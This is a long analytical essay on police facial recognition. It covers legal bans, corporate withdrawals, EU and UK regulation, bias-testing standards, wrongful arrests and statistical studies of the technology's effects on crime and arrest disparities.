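In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to stop the police and all other city departments from using facial recognition. VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) quotes the board's main finding, that the technology's danger to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The board added that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. The board didn't mention error rates in this finding. False matches could worsen racial injustice, but so could accurate software that police use mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

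Supporters of the law criticised the technology's mistakes, but for campaigners bias was only one of several reasons to ban it. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the law, said that using software and cameras to identify people was "not ready for prime time", which left room for a better version. EFF, a digital rights group, said the software tended to misidentify women and people of colour, but argued that even if developers fixed those failures, governments could soon use it to track people in real time. The coalition behind the law called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy" in a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California.

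*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reports that the false arrest of Denise Green helped prompt the city's review of its policy. A number-plate reader, not a facial recognition system, had mistaken her car for a stolen one. According to Peskin's fact sheet on the *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance*, the ordinance requires public oversight, written policies and audits for every surveillance technology that city departments use, not only facial recognition.

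Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California passed bans later in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. The wording of such laws is weak evidence of what each council thought, because campaigners offer ready-made text. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* contains San Francisco's finding on civil liberties, and a city only needs to fill in its name.

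Some of these restrictions did not last. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, after murders had risen. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, then replaced that law a year later with one that permits a list of uses. The new law requires software that has found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and shows only "minimal" variation between demographic groups. Lawmakers thus treated bias as a fault that suppliers could fix before police use resumed. However, the 98% requirement concerns missed matches, while the largest demographic gaps NIST found were in false matches.

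Baker counted at least five states with bans or limits in February 2022: Maine, Vermont, Virginia, Massachusetts and New York. Bills for a federal moratorium failed in 2020, 2021 and 2023, so most American limits on police use have come from cities and states. Regulators and courts have also restricted facial recognition in a few cases, such as the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the 2024 settlement that changed police practice in Detroit.

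### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised

In June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for bias testing. Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on the technology grounded in human rights.

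All three had faced public criticism over bias, IBM and Microsoft after *Gender Shades* and Amazon after the ACLU's test. Yet none of them promised to return once it had closed the gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for legislation, and IBM objected to certain uses of the technology.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from doing facial recognition with the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometric system that includes face matching, and argued that this did not break its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

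Baker thinks these withdrawals did serious damage. He argues that accusations of racism drove large, responsible companies away from the technology and left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian ones. He points out that Chinese and Russian companies held the top six places in a 2019 NIST test of one-to-one comparisons and still dominated the rankings in December 2021. The highest-ranked American company by then was Clearview AI, which regulators in several Western countries had penalised. He fears that the United States may have lost the market for good.

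The 2019 ranking cannot support this argument, because it came before the companies withdrew. NIST also ranks accuracy rather than sales, and Amazon had not entered the 2019 tests. Western suppliers have not disappeared either. The French company IDEMIA claimed first place in NIST's mugshot search in August 2026, and the German company Cognitec supplied the search software for Britain's national police database. Baker is more convincing on the narrower point that police could still buy the technology elsewhere, so the withdrawals did not stop them from using it.

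If Baker is right that accusations of bias drove these companies away from police work, then the accusations did more than produce better police software, which also counts against the diversion argument. Baker regards the companies' withdrawal as a serious mistake, while Hassein, who wanted police to have no such software, would presumably welcome it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of facial recognition and sets conditions on others. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists untargeted scraping among the banned practices. This means using an AI system to collect faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a facial recognition database. Clearview AI built its database from web photographs, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several European data protection authorities fined it heavily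 between 2022 and 2024 under older privacy law.

The ban applies no matter how well the resulting system works. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, police may still search the web for images of a particular criminal or a group of victims, and the ban does not cover scraping done without AI.

The Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a general prohibition with three narrow exceptions:

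- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or another specific, imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

*Recital 35*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, says a judge or independent authority must approve each use of live identification, normally in advance. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. *Recital 32*, reproduced by the European Commission, first objects that live identification can affect the privacy of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. It then adds that inaccurate systems can produce biased results. Eliminating the errors would answer only the second objection.

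Another ban covers software that uses people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. This is close to the sorting that Stark feared. The ban, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections, so a laboratory can still sort its test photographs by race to look for differences in error rates.

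Error gaps matter most to the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 54* gives only one danger as the reason for putting remote identification in this category, that inaccurate systems can produce biased results and discriminate, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Suppliers will have to check their data for bias, and in most cases two people will have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* explains that legislators added some of the conditions because retrospective searches are intrusive. These searches must be targeted and use legally acquired footage.

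The bans on scraping, live identification and sorting by race have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for remote identification to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards. The EU has therefore acted faster against surveillance than against inaccuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from the diversion argument.

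The same amendment allows organisations that use a high-risk system, as well as those that supply it, to process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help a police force follow the advice of Grother and colleagues and measure errors on its own images, but the amendment does not require anyone to do so.

### Britain's consultation and promised law

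On 4 December 2025 the British government opened a ten-week consultation on a law for police use of facial recognition. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) records that the minister wanted to support the technology's adoption with clearer rules. She raised questions about public confidence and the state's power over its citizens' biometric data.

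A government-commissioned test published alongside the consultation had found that the search software on the national police database was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian people than white people. *UK reconsiders facial-recognition regulatory regime after evidence of bias* (Figueiredo, 2025) describes how lawmakers and the data protection regulator demanded explanations. They did so days after the consultation opened, so their demands cannot have prompted it, though the findings themselves could have influenced ministers earlier. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, complained that the failures "have been known for some time" without anyone telling the communities affected.

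The government had promised a response within 12 weeks, but it took almost nine months after the consultation closed. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promised a law covering the police and other public bodies, along with a single oversight body. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to use the technology proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present. Independent testers will have to check it for bias by age, sex and race, and the new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Businesses will get a separate code.

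The announcement also shows why critics distrust technical fixes. The Home Office described a new algorithm for retrospective searches as "without bias" and said that forces could start using it in 2027, although no laboratory test can establish that software is without bias in every use. It had also spent £11 million on tripling the number of vans equipped for live facial recognition. The government did, however, promise limits on when police may use the technology as well as better software.

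William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, monitors police use of biometrics. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he argues that live facial recognition conflicts directly with privacy and with freedom of movement, expression and assembly. He does not mention differences in error rates between demographic groups. He supports the plan but asks how the government will define proportionality, enforce the rules in the commercial sector and pay for the watchdog. The government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

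### A standard for reporting group differences

Bias research has had its most direct influence on technical standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), which sets out how testers should measure and report differences between demographic groups in recognition errors, failures to capture a usable image and the time a system takes. A tester following the standard could therefore have caught the kiosk whose face detector missed many people with darker skin.

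For two groups, the standard lets testers report the gap as a difference or a ratio. For more than two groups, they can use the Gini coefficient or compare the worst group's rate with the geometric mean of all the rates. With n groups and error rates e₁ to eₙ, the second measure is

largest error rate / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three groups have false match rates of 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04%. Their geometric mean is 0.02%, so the measure is 2, although the highest rate is four times the lowest. Like NIST's ratio measure, the measure does not work if any group has no errors. A buyer would need each group's error rate to tell how much of an apparent improvement comes from the choice of measure.

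ISO's standard offers no guidance on finding the causes of a gap, and it excludes software that estimates emotion, gender or age. It would therefore not cover the software tested in *Gender Shades*, the paper that did most to make bias a public issue. The committee responsible began work on a revision in January 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and a system that passes every test in it could still be used to scan every person in a crowd.

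### Which measures depend on error gaps

None of these measures would end automatically if error gaps vanished, but some would lose their main justification.

| Measure | Main stated reason | If error gaps vanished |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | Civil liberties, racial injustice and government monitoring | The main reasons would remain |
| IBM's withdrawal | Mass surveillance and racial profiling | The reasons would remain |
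| Amazon's and Microsoft's limits | Lack of legislation | The reason would remain |
| Virginia's 2022 law | Accuracy, with limits on purpose | Software would pass the group test, but the other limits would remain |
| EU ban on untargeted scraping | Mass surveillance and privacy | The reasons would remain |
| EU ban on most live police use | Constant surveillance, then biased errors | The first reason would remain |
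| EU high-risk rules | Biased errors, with intrusiveness for retrospective searches | Much of the justification would go |
| Britain's proposed law | Proportionality, public confidence and bias | Only the bias tests would lose their purpose |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Measuring group differences | It would be needed only to check that gaps had not returned |

The table is evidence against the strong claim that attention to bias prevents people from addressing surveillance, since many of the same campaigners and legislators worked on both. It cannot show that bias research caused the restrictions. *Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 and NIST's large study in December 2019, but the three companies acted only when protests against police violence spread across the United States. The research may have given the companies a reason to act, or a respectable way to explain a decision they already favored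 because of the protests.

The record also shows only what people did, so it can't show whether bias research led some legislators to settle for accuracy tests when they would otherwise have proposed a ban. Comparing governments helps a little. The EU and Britain had access to the same published research on bias, but the EU banned most live facial recognition by police while Britain bought more facial recognition vans. That difference probably has more to do with how they weigh policing against privacy than with the error rates.

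## Police use: field records, trials and wrongful arrests

Testers in a laboratory know who is in each photograph, but police usually don't. Police also choose the threshold, search with whatever picture they have and decide what to do about the result. Records from Britain and the United States show that these choices can matter as much as the software, although most include only the number of searches and arrests, and very few include the number of mistakes.

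### Britain's national database

The government-commissioned test published in December 2025 concerned the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. UK forces run about 25,000 face searches on it every month, typically with pictures from security cameras, phones or social media. A trained operator compares the results with the original picture, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. *Summary* (2025), the government's account of the test, stresses that a match is intelligence, not evidence.

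The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test as a "technology evaluation", putting stored photographs through the software instead of watching officers use it. The photographs came from a set that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses to study differences between groups. When the right person was in the gallery, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the setting police used.

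NPL also measured how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery returned a face anyway. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the rates at a lower threshold:

| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong face |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
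| Black women | 9.9% |

Black women account for most of the gap between Black and white people. The rate for Black men was ten times the white rate, and the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. Multiplying these percentages by 25,000 searches a month would not give a reliable estimate of how many people police misidentified, because the rates depend on the threshold and on who is in the gallery, and nobody knows how many police searches are for people who aren't in the database.

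Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when the test came out. Jones (2026), the policing minister, says in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of the bias that October. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal documents to show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

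The forces had a real complaint, but the two percentages can't show how serious it was. The higher threshold removed every possible match from 42 searches in 100. The forces lost very little unless many of those matches were the right person, in which case some offenders went unidentified. Following up a few hundred of the lost matches would have helped to settle this. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, said the episode raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

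Newer software might have made the choice less stark. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, when the current version was 5.9. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company says its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, though this is the supplier's own claim. The Home Office instead bought a replacement from Idemia, and National Physical Laboratory staff tested that too. According to *Summary*, the replacement can run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. The Home Office planned to test it in police work in early 2026, nearly two years after the draft findings.

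The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### What the police inspectors found

The government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied too heavily on these matches and did not make enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches,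 and they had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The missing records make the original question very hard to answer. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. If an officer doesn't record why somebody became a suspect, a later reviewer can't trace the mistake back to the software. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

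In early 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The ICO has since audited five forces and found that they complied with data protection law better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. Live cameras attract most of the protests, but a search at a desk is harder to see than a van with cameras on a busy street.

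The laboratory's hit rate of over 99% is also a poor guide to how often a search helps an investigation. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate, which found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken there between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition. Bad pictures account for only part of the gap between the laboratory's 99% and the Scottish match rate of 2%, because the laboratory figure excludes searches for people who aren't in the gallery, and police often make such searches.

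### Live cameras in London

Live facial recognition has spread quickly. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that police scanned 8.6 million faces in one year, up from 4.7 million the year before.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, in place of its usual vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the force's results:

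| Croydon pilot | |
|---|---|
| Operations | 24 |
| Faces scanned | 470,000 |
| Arrests | 173 |
| False alerts | 1 |
| Wrongful arrests | 0 |

The police scanned about 2,700 faces for each arrest. The Met also announced a fall in crime, but determining whether the cameras caused it requires a comparison with similar areas.

The early London trials went very differently. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) describe six trials they watched, partly from police control rooms. The system raised 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Officers dismissed 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 (64%) were the wrong person, even though an officer had already compared the two faces and approved the match.

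At the time the Met preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces it had scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both calculations are legitimate. The Met's figure measures the risk that a person walking past the camera will trigger a false alert, while Fussey and Murray's measures how much an officer should trust an alert. The Croydon results are far better by either measure. If the 173 arrests all followed correct alerts, over 99% of alerts were right.

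Software improved greatly between the two sets of trials, so a large improvement is believable. But Fussey and Murray were independent observers, whereas the Croydon figures come from the force that wants to expand the system. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, points out in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the Met published its results without the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim of a single false alert. The force told Statewatch that information on the project would appear in its annual report around October 2026. The published results also omit missed matches. To measure those, the police would have to send volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist past the cameras and count how many the system fails to spot.

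A false alert can cause harm without leading to an arrest. In 2024 the Met's system misidentified Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, and officers held him for 30 minutes until he proved who he was. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met, but in April 2026 the High Court ruled that the force's scanning did not breach human rights or privacy law.

### The disputed finding of no significant bias

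One false alert can't show whether the Croydon system makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. The Met relies for that on a 2023 NPL test of its software, which the Japanese company NEC makes. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says the software has settings at which there is no statistically significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that there was a statistically significant difference at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, with more false matches for Black people than for white or Asian people.

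The test could find "no significant difference" even if the groups' rates differed, because it recorded only eight false matches at the middle settings. If three equally large groups had identical false match rates, any given group would still receive four or more of the eight about 26% of the time. A group with twice the rate of the other two would be expected to receive four, which a statistical test would treat as compatible with chance. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but it also leaves too few of them to prove that the system treats groups equally.

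In Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*, civil society groups also dispute the reassurance, arguing that police will use the technology in a discriminatory way whatever the software's error rates. NPL did not test this, since stored photographs don't show which streets the police choose or whom they put on a watchlist. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has noticed differences in practice between forces at recent live deployments.

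Essex Police said it would set its match threshold at "0.6 or above" to keep false matches even between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch objected, pointing out that this number came from the test of NEC's software, while Essex uses Corsight's. Match scores have no common scale across products, so a threshold that is safe for one may be useless for another. The force paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

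NPL has since tested the Corsight software with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. Essex Police now has a test of the software it uses, though the caution about small numbers of false matches may also apply to this test.

### How well people check the software

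Experiments suggest that having a trained person check every facial recognition result is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Police forces usually cite this check when critics raise the problem of false matches.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates chosen by software that screens passport applications. Participants had to decide whether the target was on the list, and they made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. This is harder than comparing two random strangers because the software selects people who look alike. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which suggests that thorough training improves accuracy but practice alone does not.

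The software's answer can also influence the person checking it. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels moved their ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers remained just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. The volunteers had nothing at stake, whereas an officer who might arrest the wrong person may be more careful or feel more pressure to find somebody.

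This matters for systems with two human checks, like the one for Britain's national database. Suppose the software returns 100 wrong faces, and an operator and an investigator, working independently, would each accept 20% of them. Four would get past both. But if the investigator knows that the operator has confirmed a match, and so accepts 60% of the wrong faces he sees, 12 would get through. Hiding the operator's opinion from the investigator would take almost no effort, although he would still know that somebody had thought the face worth passing on.

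### The arrest of Robert Williams

In the United States, the best evidence of harm comes from individual wrongful arrests. Robert Williams's case shows how several weaknesses can combine. In 2018 somebody stole from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and the police had security video of the thief. The case then went wrong in four places:

1. Police searched with a poor image. The Federation of American Scientists reprints it beside the picture of Williams and notes that a human has a hard time telling whether they show the same man.
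2. The software proposed Williams, which was a false match.
3. Police put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to someone who had not been present at the theft and had only seen the video. That person picked Williams.
4. Police arrested him without independent evidence that he was the thief.

The line-up added almost no evidence to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the witness, who knew the thief only from the same video, then picked the photograph that looked most like the thief. An eyewitness who had seen the thief in person would have added some new information, but even such a witness is more likely to pick the wrong person by mistake when the search has found a close lookalike.

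Better software or a refusal to search with such a bad picture might have avoided the false match. But a rule requiring independent evidence would have prevented the arrest even with the same picture and false match, so the lack of that evidence was the most important of the four failures.

Police missed even plainer warnings in other cases. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police also wrongly arrested, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, accused of an assault, after police ran a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home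 because she could not pay her bills.

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by March 2026. That spring, the local news site BridgeDetroit cited an ACLU count of at least 14. Both counts are minimums compiled from public cases, so the higher one is the better guide to how many are known.

Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black. Biased software may have contributed, but Detroit's records suggest that the choice of whom to search for may matter just as much. Police there made 115 searches in 2020, and all but four were for Black suspects. Even software with equal error rates would have produced nearly all its false matches in searches for Black people. The cases show that the harm is unequal, but they can't show how much of it comes from differences in the software's error rates and how much from the choice of whom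 to search for.

### Detroit after the settlement

When Woodruff was arrested in 2023, Detroit already had rules against some of these mistakes. Its 2019 policy limited facial recognition searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve every match, and prohibited arrests based on a match alone.

The 2024 settlement with Williams went further by barring police from holding a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The department says it has finished the audit, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

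BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* give the number of searches for five years:

| Year | Searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Searches fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. The department attributes this to the new rules, which took effect in August 2024, and the timing broadly fits. But searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and Woodruff's lawsuit may also have made officers more cautious. The Michigan State Police runs searches for other forces, but the department says its published reports include those run for its detectives. If that is right, detectives have not simply moved their searches to the state police.

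The yield also fell, from 60% of searches producing a possible match in 2020 to only one search in nine producing a lead in 2025. With so few searches, this may be chance. The department has no data on how often facial recognition led to an arrest or a conviction, so it is also unclear what Detroit gave up by searching less. The ACLU welcomes the fall in searches but wants there to be none. The department still defends the technology as a useful source of leads.

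### Immigration officers' phones

Detroit's rules treat a match as a lead that police must confirm, but US immigration officers have used facial recognition much more directly, to identify people in person. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People, Leaked Emails Show*, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs to find the person's name and immigration record. According to a government document that 404 Media later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

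Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE officials had told his committee that they regarded an apparent match as "definitive", and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. If officers follow that practice, they may dismiss evidence that could expose a false match. A person stopped in the street also has less protection than a suspect in Detroit, because the scan, the decision and the detention can all happen within minutes. Thompson is a critic of the agency, and his account does not show how often officers have acted this way.

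An accurate app would spare citizens from mistaken detention. It would also help officers find more of the immigrants they are looking for, which is a benefit or a harm depending on one's view of the enforcement.

### No count of all searches

The 14 known wrongful arrests are not enough to show whether police facial recognition is dangerous or very rarely fails, because no agency publishes the national number of arrests that followed a facial recognition search. Fourteen mistakes would be about one in 210 if there were 3,000 such arrests, and one in 7,000 if there were 100,000. The national total must be higher than 3,000, since New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

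The number of wrongful arrests is just as uncertain. The known cases came to light mainly because somebody sued or a journalist investigated. New Jersey requires the authorities to tell defendants when police have used facial recognition, but in places without such a rule an innocent person may never learn why police suspected them. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The count also excludes people whom officers questioned and released, or stopped in the street as they did Thompson.

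Detroit comes closest to having figures for both searches and wrongful arrests. In 2023 its police made 100 searches, one of which led to Woodruff's arrest. A rate of 1% would be alarming, but one known case in 100 searches is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. Detroit may also be unrepresentative, because a city with a bad record might attract more lawsuits and reporters. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) puts the number of searches in New York at about 26,000, but oversight there had gaps, so the number that went wrong may be unknown.

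Police forces could fix much of this by logging each search with the quality of the picture, the threshold, the race and sex of the person searched for, and what happened to anyone the software suggested as a match. Even a count of searches can be hard to get. When BridgeDetroit asked the Michigan State Police how many searches Detroit had requested since 2020, the agency wanted $1,000 to produce the records.

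## Statistical studies of crime, arrests, protest and innovation

Even complete police logs could not show how facial recognition affects a city, because they don't record what would have happened without it. London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest number per person ever, and the head of the Metropolitan Police gave facial recognition some of the credit, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But murder rates rise and fall for many reasons. Axios' *Violent crime keeps falling in biggest U.S. cities* (2026) reports that homicides in many large American cities fell by 17.2% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A city that had switched on a new system in January 2026 and seen the same fall would only have matched the others.

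Researchers can rarely choose at random which cities get facial recognition, so they rely on natural experiments, in which they infer cause from changes they did not make.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

Matching compares places that use a technology with similar places that don't. In a hypothetical country with ten large cities and ten small ones, police arrest Black people at four times the white rate in every large city and at twice the white rate in every small one. Eight of the large cities use facial recognition, but only two of the small ones do. The average ratio is then 3.6 in cities with the software and 2.4 in cities without it, even though the software has no effect. Comparing cities of similar size removes the false effect.

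Cities differ in much more than size, so researchers often combine many characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability p that a city with those characteristics would use the software. Here p is 0.8 for a large city and 0.2 for a small one. Each city with the software gets a weight of 1/p, and each city without it gets 1/(1 − p). Among cities with the software, a small city therefore counts four times as much as a large one, and both groups end up with the same mix of sizes. This method cannot correct for anything the researchers did not measure. If aggressive police chiefs buy more software and also arrest more Black people, and no dataset records how aggressive a chief is, researchers will wrongly attribute some of those arrests to the software.

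Difference-in-differences follows the same places over time. It needs at least four numbers, such as these invented homicide rates:

| Homicides per 100,000 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| City that adopts facial recognition | 20 | 15 |
| City that does not | 16 | 14 |

The estimated effect is the change in the first city minus the change in the second:

(15 − 20) − (14 − 16) = −3

The method compares each city with its own past, so it does not matter that the first city was more violent to begin with. But the method does assume that both cities' rates would have changed by the same amount without the software, which researchers call parallel trends. This assumption is doubtful if a city adopts the software because crime has just jumped. New Orleans was considering whether to undo its ban after homicide reports rose 67% over two years, according to *U.S. cities are backing off banning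 facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022). Suppose the adopting city in the table normally had a rate of 17 and a temporary spike had raised it to 20. The end of the spike would lower the rate by three and the general decline would lower it by another two, which accounts for the whole fall to 15.

### Two studies of American cities

Two studies that share authors used these methods on American police forces and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, used propensity scores to compare cities in a single year. They combined the scores with a second statistical model, so the estimate would still be right if one of the two models was wrong. A later study followed a smaller set of cities for 24 years and used difference-in-differences. Its summary appears in *Police facial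 recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a page from the German crime prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag.

| | Single-year study | 24-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,136 | 268 |
| Period | 2016 | 1997–2020 |
| Method | Matching by propensity score | Difference-in-differences |
| Crime | Not an outcome | Less homicide and felony violence |
| Racial disparity in arrests | Wider, mainly among adults | No increase for violent offences |

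In the single-year study, police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. The summaries of both studies give the direction of each effect but not its size, so readers can't tell from them whether the software might have prevented one homicide in 100 or one in five.

The researchers' public writing also changed in tone. In 2023 Thaddeus Johnson, a former police officer who teaches criminology, co-wrote the magazine article *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*. In a later article, Johnson and Johnson wrote that "when applied responsibly, facial recognition saves lives".

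### Why the American results differ

Both results could be true because they concern different arrests. Officers have much more choice about whether to arrest someone for drug possession or disorderly conduct than for murder. If facial recognition widened racial gaps only in arrests for minor offences, the 24-year study would have missed it because it examined arrests for violent offences.

A comparison within 2016 cannot show whether the wider disparity came before or after cities adopted the software. Cities that bought facial recognition early may already have policed Black neighbourhoods more heavily, and matching corrects for this only as far as census and crime data reflect it.

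In New York, facial recognition led to fewer than 600 arrests a year, out of well over 100,000. If other police forces used it as rarely, it could hardly have changed a city's overall arrest rate by much. Johnson and Johnson attribute the disparity to several factors, including too few Black faces in training data, officers' belief that the software is infallible, and officers' own biases. The training data can't explain much of the disparity, because false matches of Black people would not lower arrest rates for white people, and the known wrongful arrests are far too few to show up in statistics for 1,136 cities.

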